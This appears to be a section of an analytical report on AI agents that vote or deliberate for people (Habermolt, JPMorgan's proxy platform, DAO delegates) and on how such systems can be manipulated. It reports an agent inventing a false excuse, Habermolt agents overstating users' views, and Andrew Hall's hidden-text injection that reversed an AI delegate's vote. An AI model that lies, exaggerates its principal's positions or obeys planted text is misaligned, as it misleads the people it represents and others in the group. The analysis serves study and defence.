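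Project Deal produced another example of partial knowledge. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but did not know what he owned. A mistake like this costs one person some money, and he could resell the snowboard. But if a delegate votes for a week when its household is away, the household may be unable to undo the decision.

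Another agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, apologised for a slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, and the visit went ahead. But an agent that invents an excuse for a late reply could also invent a reason why its household can't travel in June. The other delegates might then drop the coast house from the list, even though neither the agent nor its principal meant to mislead anyone.

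## Observation of working systems that choose or vote for people

The experiments with real money and belongings involved trades, not votes. A few working systems already let software rank options or vote in group decisions. The best documented is Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users and produce one statement for the whole group. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the site and reports that 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations by May 2026.

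### How Habermolt picks a statement

An agent first interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what it considers important in a free-text memory. The agent reviews the open deliberations at intervals the user sets and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. The user need not be present or even know about the deliberation. Users can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about that topic. People who run their own agents elsewhere can connect them to the site.

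After joining, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences for its user. It is instructed not to hedge but to admit when the memory gives no clear position. The agent can read everyone else's opinions and, if it judges that an important position is missing, propose a statement that expresses common ground, whereas in the Habermas Machine a central model drafts the statements. Each Habermolt agent then ranks all the candidate statements by how well they match its user's values.

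The system combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements. Suppose four agents rank three statements y, x, z; three rank them x, y, z; and two rank them z, x, y. Statement x beats y by five to four and z by seven to two, so x wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, such as y over z and z over x. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is stronger than that rival's strongest chain back.

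A deliberation has no rounds and stays open, with a provisional result, until the person who created it closes it. When an agent adds a statement, the system inserts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking and recomputes the winner. The other agents can move the statement up or down the next time they check the site. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the system recomputes the winner after an edit.

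### What happened on the site

Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, using a score that approaches 1 as texts become more alike. Opinions averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory alone and 0.649 when they wrote them after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

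These results suggest that the models' own views fill gaps in what agents know about their users, much as the prior does in Chen and colleagues' model of digital representatives. But similar opinions may still be accurate, since the users may agree with one another. Also, only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave those interviews may have had stronger or more unusual views than the rest.

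Few users corrected their agents. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, eight had ever revised one. The site sends users a weekly email highlighting the action that a language model judges most likely to misrepresent them. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong, about half of them prompted by a similar email. Nine ended in a saved revision, and in the other three the user gave up. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point but still argued for world government.

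A common complaint was that the agent had stated the user's view too strongly. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. These agents exaggerated without anyone asking them to, perhaps because they had been instructed not to hedge. An observer who saw only the original opinion might have mistaken it for a deliberate attempt to pull the group towards an extreme. Saving a correction usually updates the agent's memory and so affects its future opinions, but the site does not correct similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere.

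Low and colleagues also worried that agents would write statements to win the ranking rather than to represent their users. They compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations, using two language models to judge which statements best fitted the agents' opinions and profiles. Habermolt's statements came first with both judges, although they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. The researchers concluded that letting agents both write and rank statements had not put Habermolt at the disadvantage they expected. But no users judged the statements, and the comparison did not test whether anyone had tried to manipulate the result.

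### Openings for manipulation in Habermolt

Low and Duys (2026), in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, acknowledge that people could game their method by sending several agents or pushing an agent towards a more extreme position. They report no case of either and leave a game-theoretic analysis of the rule to later research.

Adding extra agents would have the effect that the theory of multiple identities predicts. In the example with nine agents, x beats y by five to four. If a supporter of y added two more agents with the ranking y, x, z, y would win by six to five. The extra agents would also submit opinions, which other agents read before drafting statements.

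Exaggeration would have to work less directly, because the Schulze method uses only the order of the statements, and stronger language gives an agent's ranking no extra weight. But an extreme opinion might influence the statements that other agents write in search of common ground. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this could happen in a different system. Twenty-seven people each name their ideal room temperature, and the system summarises their answers as three representative temperatures, which it chooses to minimise the total squared distance between each answer and the nearest representative.

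With honest answers, the summary is 15, 25 and 35°C. If someone who wants 32°C claims to want 55°C, the summary becomes about 17.9, 32.8 and 55°C. The middle value is now close to the 32°C that person wants, and others may mistake it for the centre of opinion. A claim of 54°C would have moved the middle value only to 25.6°C. If the system published the median answer instead, nobody would gain by exaggerating. Behrens and colleagues hypothesize that summaries by language models could also reward extreme positions, but they don't test this.

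Habermolt's design also allows other kinds of manipulation, although its builders do not report that anyone has used them. The site shows how the agents have ranked the statements, so a user can edit a ranking after seeing the others. In the same example, the four agents that prefer y could bury x by reporting y, z, x. Statement z would then beat x by six to three, y would beat z by seven to two, and x would still beat y by five to four. The chain from y through z to x would be stronger than x's direct victory over y, so y would win.

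In a single vote, the four agents would need to predict the other rankings. On Habermolt, their users could enter the false rankings, see the result, and change them back if the plan fails. Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in the records of each deliberation, which they take as further evidence that users rarely revise anything. But the system also changes rankings whenever someone adds a statement, so the records may keep only the latest version.

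An agent can change the winner by adding a statement that the other agents haven't yet considered. Suppose agent A ranks three statements x, y, z, agent B ranks them y, z, x, and agent C ranks them z, x, y. A then proposes a fourth statement, w, and ranks it first. If the system inserts w in second place for B and C, w beats x by three to nothing and beats y and z by two to one each, so it wins even though neither B nor C has ranked it. B and C can demote w later, but the creator of the deliberation could close the deliberation first. This doesn't work if one statement already beats all its rivals and most agents rank that statement above the place where the system inserts w.

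Automatic placement also weakens the Schulze method's protection against clones, which depends on every voter ranking a near-copy next to the original. The system puts the copy in the middle of each ranking, wherever the original stands, so the protection doesn't apply until the agents move the copy next to the original.

### AI advice on shareholder votes

Companies hold thousands of shareholder votes each year, and the asset managers who vote for investors have long relied on advice from two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using proxy advisers for votes at American companies. It planned to use an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, to help manage votes and analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* (2026).

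Accounts differ on how much authority the platform has. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm, which manages more than $7 trillion, would rely solely on it. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving recommendations to portfolio managers, which makes it an adviser rather than a delegate. Banking Dive reports that JPMorgan's chief executive had earlier promised portfolio managers a larger part in voting. How much this distinction matters in practice depends on how often the managers overrule the platform. Players in Zhu and colleagues' trading game usually sent the adviser's offers unchanged. IPE, which covers pension investment, reports a similar disagreement over AI in shareholder voting generally. Supporters expect it to free staff for important decisions, while critics fear it will make voting mechanical.

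The news prompted the political scientist Andrew Hall to build his own version, which he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He first gave Claude Opus 4.5 his views on corporate governance and asked how to vote on a proposal that Microsoft should report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. Hall then inserted text that human readers would not notice. The text falsely claimed that major investors and advisers supported the proposal, but did not change what the proposal asked Microsoft to do. The delegate then recommended voting yes.

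Hall also instructed an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to follow ISS's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent, though small changes in their wording noticeably changed the rate. This version was harder to mislead, but it reversed its recommendation on one proposal after Hall added a visible passage claiming broad investor support. He concedes that such a passage would look out of place in a real proposal.

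This was an informal trial by one person, and Hall reports successful attacks without saying how many attempts failed. He says newer models often recognise hidden text as an attack. He recommends treating AI as one adviser among many and warning users when a small change in wording reverses the advice.

The failure matters because voting theory treats a yes-or-no majority vote as safe from voters who misstate their preferences to gain an advantage. In Hall's case, the proposal's author would gain by changing how the delegate read the proposal, without the delegate misstating any preferences. Hall expects that a few AI systems could come to advise most shareholders. Proposal writers would then tailor their text to those systems, and a single misleading passage could shift many votes at once.

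### AI delegates in organisations that vote by token

AI delegates already vote in some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online groups whose members vote with digital tokens. A member's voting weight usually depends on how many tokens they hold or have borrowed. Arbitrum DAO lent 7 million of its ARB tokens to Event Horizon, a project meant to give more people a meaningful vote.

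Event Horizon reports an average of about 10 to 15 voters per proposal in its first six months, then a sharp rise, which it attributes to AI agents. After the rise, each voter represented about 43,000 ARB, enough to tie for roughly 65th place among the DAO's largest voters. Dividing 7 million ARB by 43,000 gives around 160 voters. In Event Horizon's "Emperor-Consul" model, a user describes their general wishes in a chat, and the agent acts on them until told otherwise and reports how it voted.

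The pool could also give people a reason to use several identities. Someone who divides their own tokens among ten accounts gains no voting power, because the total is unchanged. But if the pool lends every participant an equal share of tokens, a second account adds the voting power of another 43,000 ARB unless Event Horizon can detect it. There is no public evidence that anyone has used extra accounts this way.

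The pool's published records show how it voted and summarise the reasons. In one case, Event Horizon reports that 78 votes were based on much the same argument, that the proposal would build a support network for young projects. If most of those votes came from agents running on one model, the agreement could reflect the users' shared opinion or the model's tendencies.

Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes another experiment, in which AI delegates vote according to openly declared biases. One supports public goods in the DAO that runs the Ethereum Name Service. People can choose a delegate whose bias they share, but declaring the bias also makes the delegate easier to predict. If its exact instructions are public, a proposer could test drafts on a copy of the delegate until it supports one.

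Not every announced system is in use. Hall mentions that NEAR, another blockchain project, is building AI delegates, but NEAR's governance body, House of Stake, listed autonomous voting in an update only as something an assistant might do in future.

### Whether a predicted vote carries a mandate

Event Horizon's move to AI agents led to a dispute over its authority. In a comment on *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one voter in the DAO supported closing the scheme and returning the tokens. The voter argued that members had approved a pool for people but never the change to agents. This objection would apply even if every agent predicted its user's wishes perfectly.

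Critics of AI representatives raise a similar point about individuals. As Low and Duys summarise the argument, an agent can know a person's preferences without having that person's authority to act on them, and a forecast of how people would vote adds little to a decision's legitimacy and barely spreads power more widely. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, though they see a role for them in informal public debate. They think some parts of the democratic process have value in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the result is the same. They also argue that people with deep disagreements and unequal power need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences.

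Low and Duys accept that agents need new technical and social safeguards before they can act responsibly for anyone. But they argue that critics compare AI representation with the wrong alternative. Many decisions affect people who never take part because consulting them costs too much. Low and Duys want agents to represent those people, not to replace anyone who already takes part. Users can also still correct what their agents say.

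This reply is strongest when the user has agreed to the arrangement and would otherwise have no voice. But the right to correct an agent matters less if hardly anyone uses it, as on Habermolt. Low and Duys themselves warn that an agent nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model. The reply also doesn't answer the objection from Arbitrum, because other members of a group may refuse to count agents' votes even if the agents' users have consented.

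### How people answer when they can see earlier answers

In the Doodle polls that Zou and colleagues analysed, people who could see earlier answers ticked more slots overall, but not more of every kind of slot. Only 7,390 of the polls hid earlier answers. The table shows how often people who answered eleventh ticked other slots, counting only those who had also ticked a slot that all ten earlier respondents had ticked.

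| Earlier respondents who ticked the slot | Earlier answers visible | Earlier answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 of 10 | 44% | 55% |
| 5 of 10 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 of 10 | 70% | 69% |
| 9 of 10 | 76% | 76% |

In scheduling polls, respondents who could see earlier answers ticked fewer slots of middling popularity, and more of the least popular ones, than respondents who could not. Seeing those answers should make no difference if people simply tick every slot when they are free. A tick for a middling slot might help an inconvenient time to win, while a tick added to an unpopular slot to seem cooperative is unlikely to.

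Zou and colleagues hypothesize that people tick all their preferred slots and add inconvenient ones only if those are very popular or very unpopular. Simulations based on this rule reproduced the general pattern. Two other explanations did not fit. People would have ticked fewer unpopular slots if they were saving effort by ignoring those with no chance of being chosen, and more slots of middling popularity if they were comparing each slot with the current leader, as one standard model of tactical voting assumes.

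The evidence is only suggestive because the organisers chose whether to hide the answers. Zou and colleagues therefore had to assume that polls with hidden and visible answers covered similar events, although the overall difference in availability remained after they accounted for the numbers of respondents and slots. The ballots they describe are also sincere in the technical sense, so respondents may have concealed times when they were free without casting a false ballot.

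### Why nobody would notice most manipulation

Zou and colleagues could detect this pattern only because Doodle offered both visible and hidden polls. They found only an average difference across thousands of people and could not tell which respondents had concealed a free slot. Habermolt lets every agent read all the opinions before proposing a statement, so researchers cannot make a similar comparison from its records.

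Voting records can't show whether a ballot is sincere, because they contain the ballot but not what the voter wants. If the Coles' delegate ranks the coast last, the record looks the same whether the Coles dislike the coast or the delegate is burying it to help another option win. Habermolt also stores each agent's memory, so an investigator could look for rankings that contradict it. But a contradiction might be the agent's mistake, and if a user lied in the interview, the memory would match the false ranking.

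Withheld options are harder still to find. If a delegate knows of a cabin that everyone would prefer but never mentions it, the cabin won't appear in the record. An option may also be missing because nobody thought of it. Extra agents and misleading text in a proposal are easier to investigate because accounts and documents leave evidence, though someone has to look for it.

The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence of how common manipulation is. If delegates manipulated 100 of a system's votes and investigators had a 1 per cent chance of recognising each case, the investigators would find none 37 per cent of the time. Nor does the lack of reports show that manipulation is common and well hidden. Low and Duys observe that people don't check their agents when the outcome won't affect anything they care about. Such people also have little reason to manipulate the result. Shareholder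 votes and decisions about a DAO's treasury involve real money, so they offer a stronger incentive to manipulate than anything on Habermolt.
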